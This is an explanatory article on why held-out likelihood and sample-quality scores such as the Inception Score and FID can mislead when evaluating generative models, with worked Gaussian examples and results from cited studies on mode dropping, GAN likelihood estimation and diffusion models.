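# Why likelihood and sample-quality scores mislead about generative models, and what goodness-of-fit tests add

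## What does it mean for a generative model to fit its data?

A generative model is a probability distribution, learned from examples, that can usually produce new examples of the same kind. The main types in use today include language models, which produce text, and diffusion models, which produce images (Dobriban, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*). Others generate protein structures. People who build these models usually evaluate them with a single number, such as the probability that the model gives to new data or a score for how realistic its images look. These numbers can mislead, because a model can score well while leaving out part of the data. Statisticians have long had goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a set of observations could have come from a given distribution, and researchers have adapted them to generative models.

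A model P fits its data if it gives every kind of example the same probability as R, the distribution the data come from. Fit depends on the whole distribution, so you can't judge it from one output, however good. If a photo collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, a model that produces only flawless photos of cats fits it badly, and so does a model that produces nine cats for every dog. Whether this matters depends on the use. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, observe that a compression program needs a model that gives enough probability to every plausible image, while a program that fills in a damaged photo may need only one plausible result.

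The cats and the dogs are modes of the data, regions where examples concentrate. Mode dropping means giving a mode no probability, or far too little. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) formally defines the extreme case, in which some event has positive probability under the data and almost none under the model. In tables of records, the dropped mode is usually a rare category that never appears in the synthetic rows. Many authors call this mode collapse. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) also use the two names interchangeably in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, but they note that mode collapse, strictly speaking, means that a model's samples have very little variety, in the worst case repeating one image. A model can reach every mode and still produce near-copies within each, which Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) treat as a separate failure in *Pairing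 Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*.

### Densities and samples

The properties of a model that we can check depend on what we can compute from it. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) divides generative models into those that define an explicit density, so that we can calculate or approximate P(x) for any example x, and those that only let us draw samples.

Autoregressive models have a density. They split an example into a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image, and predict each piece from the pieces before it. The probability of the whole is then a product:

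P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Language models work this way. Flows also have a density. A flow draws random numbers z from a simple known distribution and passes them through an invertible function g. To find the density at x, one runs g backwards to recover z, then multiplies the density at z by a factor for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z. This requires z to have as many dimensions as x. Variational autoencoders avoid that restriction but give only a lower bound on log P(x).

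A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces samples but no density. Its generator turns random numbers into an example, and calculating P(x) would require adding up all the random inputs that lead to x, which is infeasible for a deep network. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, call such models implicit. They point out that these models are useful to climate scientists and ecologists, because a simulator of a process is often easier to write than a formula for its probabilities. The division is not strict, as *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) notes, because some models offer both a density and easy sampling. The companies that own the strongest models also run them on their own servers, and Dobriban notes that outsiders then see only the output and sometimes its probability. A language model that has a density may therefore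 give an evaluator only samples.

Where the density is available, the standard measure is log-likelihood. One takes examples that the model did not see in training and averages log P(x) over them. With unlimited data this average approaches E_R[log P(x)], the expected value when x comes from R. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the gap between that value and what the true distribution would get:

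KL(R‖P) = E_R[log R(x)] − E_R[log P(x)]

The KL divergence from the data distribution R to a model P, written KL(R‖P), is never negative, and it is zero only when P equals R. Nobody can compute it for photographs or text, because R is unknown. But the unknown term, the entropy of R, is the same for every model, so if P's expected log-likelihood on the data is higher than another model Q's by some amount, P's KL divergence is lower by the same amount. Reversing the arguments gives KL(P‖R), which averages over the model's samples instead of the data and can favour a different model.

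Without a density, one has to compare two collections of examples, which requires a measure of how similar two examples are. Distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure. Theis and colleagues shifted small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, one pixel at a time. The pictures looked almost unchanged, but after a shift of two pixels, the closest training image by ordinary pixel distance was already a different picture. Most scores therefore compare embeddings, the feature vectors that a pretrained network assigns to images or texts, in the hope that similar content gets similar vectors.

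### How GANs came to drop modes

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) showed how to train a generator without any density. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that each example it receives is real rather than generated. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the generator so that the discriminator gives its samples a higher probability of being real. With unlimited capacity and an optimal discriminator, the generator does best by making P equal to R, at which point the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Real networks fall short of this, often by losing modes. The generator's updates depend only on the samples it has produced, so a mode it never visits adds nothing directly to its loss. Goodfellow adds that, against a fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to send every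 random input to the single point that looks most real. The 2014 paper had already warned of this as "the Helvetica scenario", and the later tutorial called it probably the most important problem with GANs. GANs also lacked a held-out likelihood that would have revealed the missing modes. Lin and colleagues report that newer training methods have reduced mode dropping substantially, though in a test by Huang and colleagues a classic GAN loss still reached only 693 of 1,000 modes.

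### Three faulty models

A one-dimensional example is enough to tell these faults apart. Let R be an equal mixture of the normal distributions N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1). Each data point is −3 or 3, with equal probability, plus normal noise with variance 1. R has two modes, mean 0 and variance 10. The noise contributes 1 to the variance, and the squared distance from ±3 to the mean contributes 9.

Model A is N(3, 1), which matches the right-hand mode exactly but misses the left one. Model B is N(0, 10), a single broad hump with the same mean and variance as the data. Model C has both modes with the correct locations and widths, but it gives the right one a weight of 0.9 and the left one 0.1.

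| | Definition | Share below 0 | Share between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data R | ½ N(−3, 1) + ½ N(3, 1) | 50% | 2.3% |
| Model A | N(3, 1) | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Model B | N(0, 10) | 50% | 25% |
| Model C | 0.1 N(−3, 1) + 0.9 N(3, 1) | 10% | 2.3% |

Fitting a single Gaussian to data with two modes produces models like A and B, as Goodfellow illustrates. Minimising KL(R‖P), which is what maximum likelihood does, gives a wide curve over both modes, while minimising KL(P‖R) gives a narrow curve on either one of them. For the R above, the maximum-likelihood Gaussian is exactly Model B, because that fit always matches the data's mean and variance. Minimising KL(P‖R) gives almost exactly Model A or its mirror image. The two criteria disagree only because no single Gaussian can equal R. Theis and colleagues explain that most training methods lead to the same answer when the right distribution is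 among the candidates and there is enough data. The choice of measure starts to matter when none of the candidates is the right distribution.

Model C has a subtler fault, which researchers create on purpose to test evaluation metrics. *Position* (2025), a critique of current metrics, starts from a mixture of ten Gaussians and either deletes modes, as in Model A, or gradually shrinks the weights of nine of them, which passes through cases like Model C. *CADMA* (2026) similarly moves samples from six of seven Gaussians into the seventh, so for most of the experiment every mode is present but most have too few samples.

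Now suppose somebody judges the three models by looking at their samples one at a time. Every sample from Model A looks real, since half of all data points come from exactly that distribution, and every sample from Model C looks real for the same reason. Model B does much worse. About 25% of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only about 2.3% of the data lie, and its density peaks at 0, where it is roughly 28 times that of the data. Another 6% lie further than 6 from the centre, against 0.1% of the data. The viewer would call A and C flawless and B poor, although only B puts half of its samples on each side of zero.

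A more careful viewer would compare twenty samples from each model with twenty data points. They would notice the hole in Model A, because there are only two modes and both are easy to see. Model C would be harder to catch, because it puts about two samples in twenty on the left, and about one batch in eight has none there. For images, Theis and colleagues point out that a person can look at only a vanishing share of all the possibilities, so even careful inspection would not reveal a model that produces just a small fraction of the plausible images. They also found that likelihood and the visual quality of samples are largely independent in high dimensions, so neither can substitute for the other.

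### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test replaces the viewer's impression with a rule that has a known error rate. The null hypothesis here is that the model and the data have the same distribution, P = R. (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan describe GAN training in these terms, as repeatedly comparing the two distributions and using the result to change the model.) The tester chooses a test statistic, a number computed from the samples that measures how far they are from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation are true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, since the calculation already assumes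 that.

The tester also chooses a significance level, usually 0.05, before looking at the data, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. Over many uses, a test at the 0.05 level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true.

A crude test shows how these fit together. Suppose the tester knows that half of the data lie below zero. She draws six samples from a model and rejects the null hypothesis if all six fall on the same side of zero. If the model equals R, each sample is a fair coin toss, and six on one side happen with probability 2/64, or 3.1%, safely under 0.05. (Five samples would not do, since five on one side happen by chance 6.3% of the time.)

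With six samples, the test's power is 99% against Model A, because nearly every sample falls on the right, but only 53% against Model C. With twenty, the tester can reject when five or fewer fall on either side, which happens by chance 4.1% of the time, and the power against Model C rises to 99%. The power against Model B is 3.1% with six samples and 4.1% with twenty, the same as the rate of false alarms. Model B splits its samples evenly around zero, just as the data do, so the tester cannot tell them apart with this test, however many samples they draw.

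Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore does not prove that P equals R. There may be too few samples, as with Model C, or the statistic may not detect the fault, as with Model B. Greenland and colleagues point out that a large p-value shows only that the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis, and that they would not be unusual under many other hypotheses either. People often forget this. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret such results. In surveys of Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant test result to mean that there was no effect, compared with 13% when the surveys presented results as confidence intervals, which show the range of effect sizes compatible with the data.

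## What does a high likelihood leave out?

The viewer in the last section called Model A flawless after looking at its samples one at a time, but its held-out log-likelihood is very low. The two checks disagree because log-likelihood is computed on real examples, not on the model's own output. If the model misses some region of the data, a held-out example will eventually fall there and get a probability near zero.

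Log-likelihood can also be read as file size. A lossless compression program built on a model that gives an image x the probability Q(x) can store x in about −log₂ Q(x) bits. The average over held-out images is the expected file size, which is also the negative log-likelihood in base 2. (The formulas here use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Researchers usually divide by the number of pixel values and report bits per dimension, where lower is better. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels in colour, so it has 3,072 values, at 8 bits each before compression. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports 2.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, which would shrink the images from 3,072 bytes to about 960 on average.

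### Why pixels need added noise

Compression needs probabilities, but many image models produce densities, and a density has no upper limit. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a model could put a narrow spike of density on each whole number. Halving the width of the spikes doubles the density at every pixel value, which improves the likelihood score by one bit per dimension on test images as well as training images, even though the model has learned nothing about pictures.

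The standard remedy is dequantization, which means adding to every pixel value a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A narrow spike then catches only a sliver of the noisy values, and the rest get almost no density. Theis and colleagues show why the resulting number is meaningful. Let q be the model's density, and let Q(x) be the total probability that the model gives to all noisy versions x + u of an image x. For every image,

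∫ log q(x + u) du ≤ log ∫ q(x + u) du = log Q(x)

because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Averaged over images, the left side is the log-likelihood on the noisy data, and the right side is the log-likelihood of a proper discrete model. The number that people compute on noisy data can therefore understate how well the model would compress, but it can't overstate it. The understatement can matter. Shen and colleagues point out that diffusion models usually train on pixels with a little Gaussian noise and meet uniform noise only at evaluation, and this mismatch makes their likelihoods look worse.

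### Likelihoods of the three faulty models

The running example has continuous data, so it needs no dequantization. With unlimited held-out data, the averages are:

| | Average log-likelihood (nats) | KL divergence from R |
|---|---|---|
| Data R | −2.11 | 0 |
| Model A (one mode missing) | −10.42 | 8.31 |
| Model B (one wide Gaussian) | −2.57 | 0.46 |
| Model C (wrong proportions) | −2.62 | 0.51 |

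Model A fits the right half of the data well, with an average log-likelihood of −1.42, but its average on the left half is −19.42. At x = −3, the centre of the missing mode, its density is about 33 million times lower than the data density.

B scores slightly higher than C, although its samples looked much worse. C loses likelihood only because it gives the modes the wrong proportions. When a mode holds a share s of the data and the model gives it a share w, the mode contributes s · ln(s/w) to the KL divergence. For C, that is 0.80 for the left mode and −0.29 for the right, a total of 0.51. B loses almost as much by spreading its probability too widely. If C gave the left mode 12% instead of 10%, it would score higher than B. With only a few hundred held-out points, chance could also reverse the order, so a comparison this close needs a confidence interval (a later section shows how to get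 one).

Log-likelihood is therefore very sensitive to a mode that is missing altogether and fairly insensitive to one that is merely too rare. A version of C with only 1% on the left would still score about −3.7, far above A. The log-likelihood lost to wrong proportions also does not grow with the number of dimensions. If the two modes were two kinds of 32 by 32 colour photograph, a model with C's fault and no other would still lose only 0.51 nats per image, or about 0.0002 bits per dimension. Papers report likelihoods to two decimal places, which would hide this difference.

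### Good likelihood with bad samples, and the reverse

Theis and colleagues push the same arithmetic further, with an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take an excellent image model p and a hopeless one, such as white noise, and call the second one's density n. Build a mixture that draws from p 1% of the time and from the noise 99% of the time. For any image x,

log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 n(x)] ≥ log[0.01 p(x)] = log p(x) − ln 100

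So the mixture loses at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, of log-likelihood per image, even though 99 of every 100 of its samples are noise. On a 32 by 32 colour image, that loss is about 0.002 bits per dimension, while real models on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats.

The converse is a lookup table. Store the training images, and generate by picking one at random and adding Gaussian noise too faint to see. The samples look like real photographs, because they nearly are. The held-out likelihood is dreadful. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level and the closest stored image differs from a new photograph by 20 grey levels at a typical pixel. The Gaussian's exponent alone then costs 20²/2 = 200 nats per dimension, when a good model needs fewer than 2. (Detecting such copying from samples is harder than it sounds, and a later section returns to it.)

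Replacing the noise in the 99% component with the lookup table combines the two constructions. The mixture then produces realistic images nearly all the time and still loses at most 4.61 nats. So any model with a good likelihood can be turned into a mixture that has practically the same likelihood and either excellent or terrible samples, depending on the component added.

It would be natural to conclude that something is wrong with likelihood. Theis and colleagues reply that the noisy mixture may still be a very good model for other purposes. Suppose that each component also predicts something about the image, such as its label or the pixels missing from a damaged area. For a given image x, the mixture's prediction weights the good component by

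α = σ(ln p(x) − ln n(x) − ln 99)

where σ is the logistic function, which is close to 1 for large positive inputs. For a real photograph, ln p(x) exceeds ln n(x) by a huge margin and ln 99 is only 4.6, so α is practically 1. The mixture classifies and fills in images almost exactly as p does. It also compresses them almost as well, at a cost of less than one byte per image. It fails only when somebody asks it for new pictures.

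Nobody would train such constructions, and real models with higher likelihoods sometimes do produce better samples. Theis and colleagues mention a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with better likelihoods produced image patches that fooled human observers more often. But the patches were small, and all the models had been fitted by minimising KL divergence. The link may disappear with other training objectives.

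### Diffusion models whose likelihood and FID disagree

Likelihood and sample quality disagree in recent diffusion models. These models learn to remove noise from images in many small steps, and generate an image by starting from pure noise. The usual measure of their sample quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares network features of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compares the existing models EDM, which specialises in image quality, and VDM, which specialises in likelihood. It then merges them, using EDM for the early steps, when the image is still very noisy, and VDM for the last ones.

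| | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet32, bits per dimension | ImageNet32, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |
| Merged | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 6.58 |

On CIFAR-10, VDM's likelihood is better than EDM's by about 1,200 nats per image, but its FID is more than four times as high. The merged model uses VDM only when the remaining noise is almost imperceptible, yet it gets all of VDM's likelihood and keeps its FID at EDM's level. This suggests that most of the 1,200 nats come from faint pixel detail, which likelihood counts in full and FID hardly registers. The early sampling steps settle the overall structure of the picture and largely determine the FID. A model can do well on both measures, but a good result on one does not predict a good result on the other.

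*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from averaging diffusion models. A diffusion model estimates the gradient of the log-density at each point and noise level, and its training loss is the squared error of that estimate. If several models make different errors, averaging their estimates should give a smaller error than a typical single model has, and averaging did generally improve both the loss and the likelihood. On CIFAR-10, however, the average of five models had a worse FID (4.98) than the individual models had on average (4.79), and the best single model had 4.65. On FFHQ, a dataset of faces, averaging four models helped a little (23.44 against 24.20) but still did not match the best single model. The differences are modest, and each FID was computed from 10,000 samples instead of the customary 50,000, which biases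 it upward. Even so, the CIFAR-10 FID changed in the opposite direction from what the likelihoods would suggest.

### Estimating likelihoods for GANs

A GAN produces samples but no density, so for years researchers estimated a density from the samples. In the Parzen-window method, they drew perhaps 10,000 samples from the model, centred a small Gaussian on each, and treated the average of these Gaussians as the model's density. Theis and colleagues tested this method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Real training images, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243 nats, and a GAN scored 225. They then ran k-means, a simple clustering method, on the training images and used the 10,000 cluster averages as the samples. These scored 313, although a model that can produce only 10,000 fixed images has a true log-likelihood of minus infinity. This is probably because an average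 sits in the middle of its cluster, so it tends to be closer to a new digit than another real digit is. Because the estimate ranks cluster averages above real data, Theis and colleagues advise against using it to compare models.

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, found a much better estimate than the Parzen method's. They first gave the GAN a density by assuming that its output carries some Gaussian noise. The density at a test image x is then an average, over all random inputs z, of how closely the generator's output for z matches x. Picking inputs at random, as the Parzen method in effect does, fails because almost none of them produce an image near x. Annealed importance sampling starts with random inputs and gradually moves them towards those that reproduce x, through up to 10,000 intermediate distributions, with a weight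 that corrects for the moves. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) had warned that estimates of this kind tend to be too high, by an amount that may differ between models. For generators they tend to be too low, because the logarithm of the estimate is, on average, a lower bound on the true log-likelihood. Wu and colleagues also checked their estimate on images drawn from the models themselves, where the input is known and an upper bound is available. The two bounds were within about 1 nat of each other for five of the six networks and about 10 nats apart for the largest GAN.

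On 1,000 test digits, that GAN scored 627 nats, and a variational autoencoder with the same generator architecture scored 991. The Parzen estimates for the two were 300 and 351. The Parzen method also ranked a smaller autoencoder above the larger one, although the better estimate put the smaller one nearly 300 nats behind. Two GANs whose samples Wu and colleagues could not tell apart by eye differed by about 300 nats.

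Part of the GAN's trouble was visible in 100 of its samples, of which 37 were ones and only one was a two. Model C has the same fault, but it explains little of the gap of 364 nats, because getting a digit's share wrong by a factor of ten lowers the log-likelihood by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Wu and colleagues then searched for inputs that would make each generator reproduce particular digits. The autoencoders nearly always succeeded, while the GANs failed on some training and test images, which suggests that the GANs had lost particular ways of writing a digit. The GANs had not simply memorised the training set, since the large GAN's log-likelihood on training images (648) was close to that on test images.

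All these numbers depend on the assumed noise. *Entropic GANs meet VAEs* (2018) objects that Gaussian noise of fixed size may be a poor assumption in high dimensions, and instead proposes a likelihood bound for one kind of GAN. Wu and colleagues had tested more flexible noise and found that it raised every model's likelihood, but not enough to close the gap.

Sample quality and likelihood still disagree for better GANs. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) applied the method to StyleGAN-XL, which has an FID of 1.88 on CIFAR-10 but needed 7.27 bits per dimension, not much below the 8 bits of an uncompressed pixel value. A diffusion model with a worse FID, 2.92, needed 2.99 bits. When they searched a StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet for the input that best reproduced a training photo of a bird, the result was typically a realistic picture of a different bird.

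### High likelihood for the wrong images

A model can give higher likelihoods to images unlike its training data than to new images of the kind it was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this for Glow, a flow trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Its likelihoods came to 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers; fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The same reversal occurred when the training images were clothing and the test images were handwritten digits, and in other kinds of model, including variational autoencoders. Averaging five copies of Glow did not remove it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports the same effect in a diffusion model, also with CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

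Writing out the average log-likelihood removes some of the surprise. For images from a distribution S, its expected value under a model P is −H(S) − KL(S‖P), where H(S), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the images are. The entropy cancels when we compare two models on the same data, but not when we compare one model on two datasets, and house numbers are much more predictable than photographs of animals. A Glow trained on SVHN itself needs 2.057 bits per dimension there. The CIFAR-10 model needs about 0.33 more, or roughly 1,000 extra bits per image, so it fits house numbers badly even though its raw likelihood doesn't show this. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes, among other remedies, comparing the likelihood with that of a general-purpose image model or compressor, so that an image's simplicity affects both scores equally.

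Nalisnick and colleagues offered a more specific explanation for a simplified version of Glow. SVHN's pixel values have about the same mean as CIFAR-10's but a smaller variance, so SVHN's images "sit inside" CIFAR-10, closer to the peak of the density. Under Model B, likewise, points packed around 0 would average −2.07, better than the −2.57 of the real data, although real data almost never fall there. As the explanation predicts, making images greyer, which shrinks their variance, raised their likelihood. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) found in five flow architectures that simpler images concentrate where the density of the flow's random numbers is high.

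It is still puzzling that a model can assign high likelihood to images of house numbers but never generate one. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explores the idea that a region can have high density and still contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, where the log-density is about 1,536 nats above that of a typical sample, but a sample will practically never land near the centre.

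Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for these regions by steering the sampling of several diffusion models towards high density. This produced blurred or cartoon-like pictures, though the training data contained no cartoons. In a test on CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples at each noise level had a higher likelihood than the steered one. Blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 such images, higher likelihood went with a smaller PNG file, with a correlation of 97%. Ranking a model's outputs by likelihood and keeping the top few would therefore select the pictures with the least detail.

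## Why can good samples hide missing modes?

Likelihood starts from real examples, so a model that misses a mode loses heavily, as Model A did. Sample-quality scores start from the model's output. They draw examples x from the model P, rate each one with some function f, and average the ratings:

E_P[f(x)]

This average doesn't include real examples that the model never produces. Developers may use real images to build f, but they fix f before the model generates anything, so f doesn't depend on which images the model fails to produce.

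In the running example, let f(x) be log R(x), the log-density of the data distribution at x, which is a very good measure of whether a single sample looks real. Real data average −2.11 on f, as do Models A and C, while Model B, the wide Gaussian, averages −3.51. A generator that outputs the number 3 every time averages −1.61, higher than the real data. For any fixed f, a model maximises the average by repeating the single highest-scoring example, as a GAN's generator does against a fixed discriminator.

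A score can discourage this by also penalizing the model for concentrating its probability. KL(P‖R) does so, but only mildly. Model A's density is twice that of the data at nearly every point it samples, so its KL(P‖R) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though it misses half of the distribution. Its KL(R‖P) was 8.31.

### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in 2016. It needs only samples, so it works for GANs. It relies on Inception, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each generated image x, the classifier outputs a probability for every label y, written p(y|x). Averaging these over all the generated images gives the overall label mix, p(y). The score is

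IS = exp( E_P[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

The Inception Score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images are spread over many labels. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that its logarithm equals H(y) − H(y|x), the entropy of the average predicted label distribution minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The score therefore lies between 1 and the number of classes.

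Suppose there are ten classes, and a generator has memorised one perfect picture of each and produces only those ten, equally often. For every picture, p(y|x) is 1 for the right label, while p(y) is 0.1. The KL divergence is therefore ln 10, and the Inception Score, which is its exponential, is 10, the maximum. If the generator drops five of the classes, p(y) rises to 0.2 for each of the rest, and the score falls to 5. The score therefore falls when classes are missing, but not when there is too little variety within a class. Lesort, Stoian and colleagues (2018) also note in *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* that one high-quality sample per class would maximise the score.

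Different faults can also produce nearly the same score. A generator that covers all ten classes but puts 55% of its samples in one and 5% in each of the others would score 5.3, about the same as one that is missing five classes.

In the running example, suppose the classifier is the best possible one for telling whether a point came from the left or the right mode. The maximum is then 2.

| | Average log R(x) over samples | Inception-style score |
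|---|---|---|
| Data R | −2.11 | 1.99 |
| Model A (one mode missing) | −2.11 | 1.01 |
| Model B (one wide Gaussian) | −3.51 | 1.87 |
| Model C (wrong proportions) | −2.11 | 1.38 |
| Always outputs 3 | −1.61 | 1.00 |

Model A does badly here only because the classifier happens to separate the two modes. If the modes were two breeds and the classifier labelled both "dog", the data and every model in the table would score 1.00. Model B beats Model C even though a quarter of B's samples fall where there is hardly any data. A generator that alternates between −10 and 10 would score 2.00, slightly more than the data, although real points almost never appear near those values. Barratt and Sharma give a similar example with two normal distributions centred on −1 and 1, where a uniform distribution from −100 to 100 scores higher than the true distribution.

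### Further problems with the Inception Score

The Inception Score formula has no term for real images. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) criticizes it for therefore ignoring the data's own label proportions. If real data had Model C's nine-to-one proportions, a model that wrongly split its samples evenly would score higher than the data. The problem remains in the version for tabular data that Herurkar, Ali and Dengel built in *Evaluating Generative Models for Tabular Data* (2025), with a random forest as the classifier. They note that it also uses only the generated samples.

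Barratt and Sharma also found that the score depends on details unrelated to the generator. Two implementations of the Inception network, with ImageNet accuracies of 77.2% and 77.7%, gave the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images scores of 9.74 and 10.85. A gap that large could account for the improvements that new models reported over old ones. The common practice of averaging scores over ten batches of 5,000 images also affects the result, because 5,000 images are too few to estimate a mix of 1,000 labels well.

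CIFAR-10 is a poor match for the Inception classifier. The dataset's classes are broad, such as cat, truck and deer, but the labels Inception assigns most often to its images include moving van, hartebeest and milk can. Inception's predictions were also uncertain, with an average entropy of 4.66 bits for CIFAR-10 images. That is closer to the 6.51 bits for random pixels than to the 1.97 bits for photographs from ImageNet, which Inception was trained on.

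Finally, Barratt and Sharma optimized the Inception Score directly. They took images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen label, cycling through all 1,000 labels. The resulting images scored about 900 out of a possible 1,000, when the best published scores were around 10, but looked no more natural than before. Researchers who choose architectures or stopping times by Inception Score are also optimizing it, though more weakly.

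### Counting duplicates

One way to measure the variety that the Inception Score misses is to look for repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, borrowed the idea from the birthday paradox: among only 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above one half. If a generator picks uniformly from N distinct images, a batch of s images contains a duplicate with probability of about

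1 − exp(−s²/2N)

If a generator can produce N equally likely images, the chance that a batch of s images contains a repeat is one half when N is about 0.72 s². Arora and Zhang round this to s², so if batches of 400 usually contain a repeat, the generator can produce at most about 160,000 different images.

Exact repeats are rare because a GAN's output varies continuously with its random input, so they looked for near-duplicates. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, using pixel distance for faces and a classifier's embedding for CIFAR-10. A person then decided whether any pair showed essentially the same picture. A better similarity measure could only turn up more duplicates, so the estimates are upper bounds.

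Two GANs trained on faces produced duplicates at least half the time in batches of about 400, which suggests that each could generate about 160,000 distinct images, fewer than the 200,000 or so in the training set. A third type of GAN needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million distinct images, still a small number compared with all possible faces. The repeated faces did not closely match any training image, so the GANs had not simply memorised the data. In another test, the estimated number of distinct images grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. That fits an earlier theoretical result that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect that a generator produces only a small number of distinct images.

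The CIFAR-10 result shows more clearly that the Inception Score can't detect a lack of variety within a class. Arora and Zhang chose the GAN with the best score at the time, 8.59, and tested each class separately for repeated images. Cars and frogs repeated in batches of only 50, which implies about 2,500 distinct images of each, compared with 6,000 in the dataset. Cats and trucks needed batches of 100, and birds, deer, ships and aeroplanes needed 500.

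Uneven probabilities can produce duplicates even when a model generates many different images. If one image has a 10% chance of appearing and all the others are unique, a batch of 20 contains that image at least twice 61% of the time. Arora and Zhang regard such unevenness as a failure too, and in a GAN trained on bedrooms, 43 of 900 samples showed the same noise pattern. The test also failed on variational autoencoders, whose faces were too blurry for a person to tell whether two matched. More importantly for mode dropping, the test doesn't use real data. A model that produced endless different cats and no dogs would show no duplicates, and neither would Model A. *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, by Arora, Risteski and Zhang, presented the test again at the ICLR conference in 2018.

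### Training a classifier on generated images

A model trained on generated images should perform worse if those images lack variety. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) measured this effect in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every photograph in ImageNet's training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a standard classifier on the generated images, and tested it on real photographs. Lesort and colleagues had earlier done much the same with small pictures of clothing. A classifier trained on their best generator's images reached 84.4% accuracy, against 87.1% for one trained on real images. Ravuri and Vinyals found a much wider gap on ImageNet.

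Their main test case was BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN. It has a setting called truncation, which redraws any random input that lies too far from zero. A low value gives cleaner, more typical images with less variety, so the experimenters could control how much variety was lost. Guidance has a similar effect in diffusion models, and a later section describes an experiment with it. The accuracy below is top-5, the share of photographs whose true class is among the classifier's five best guesses.

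| Training images | Inception Score | Top-5 accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 332 | 91.5% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 339 | 13.2% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 316 | 32.9% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 215 | 63.0% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 109 | 65.9% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 43 | 77.6% |

At the lowest truncation, BigGAN-deep had a higher Inception Score than the real photographs, but a classifier trained on its images was nearly useless. Across the truncation settings, the correlation between Inception Score and the classifier's top-1 accuracy was −0.86. VQ-VAE-2, an autoencoder combined with an autoregressive model, had the worst Inception Score of the models compared, but classifiers trained on its images were the most accurate.

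The Inception Score can also be low for good images. Ravuri and Vinyals passed real photographs through VQ-VAE-2's encoder and decoder. The copies looked almost identical to the originals, and a classifier trained on them reached 89.5% accuracy, but their Inception Score was 204, compared with 332 for the originals.

The method gives an accuracy for each class, so it also shows which classes a model fails on. A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images never recognised a real balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener or spatula. No class had zero accuracy when the classifier was trained on VQ-VAE-2's images.

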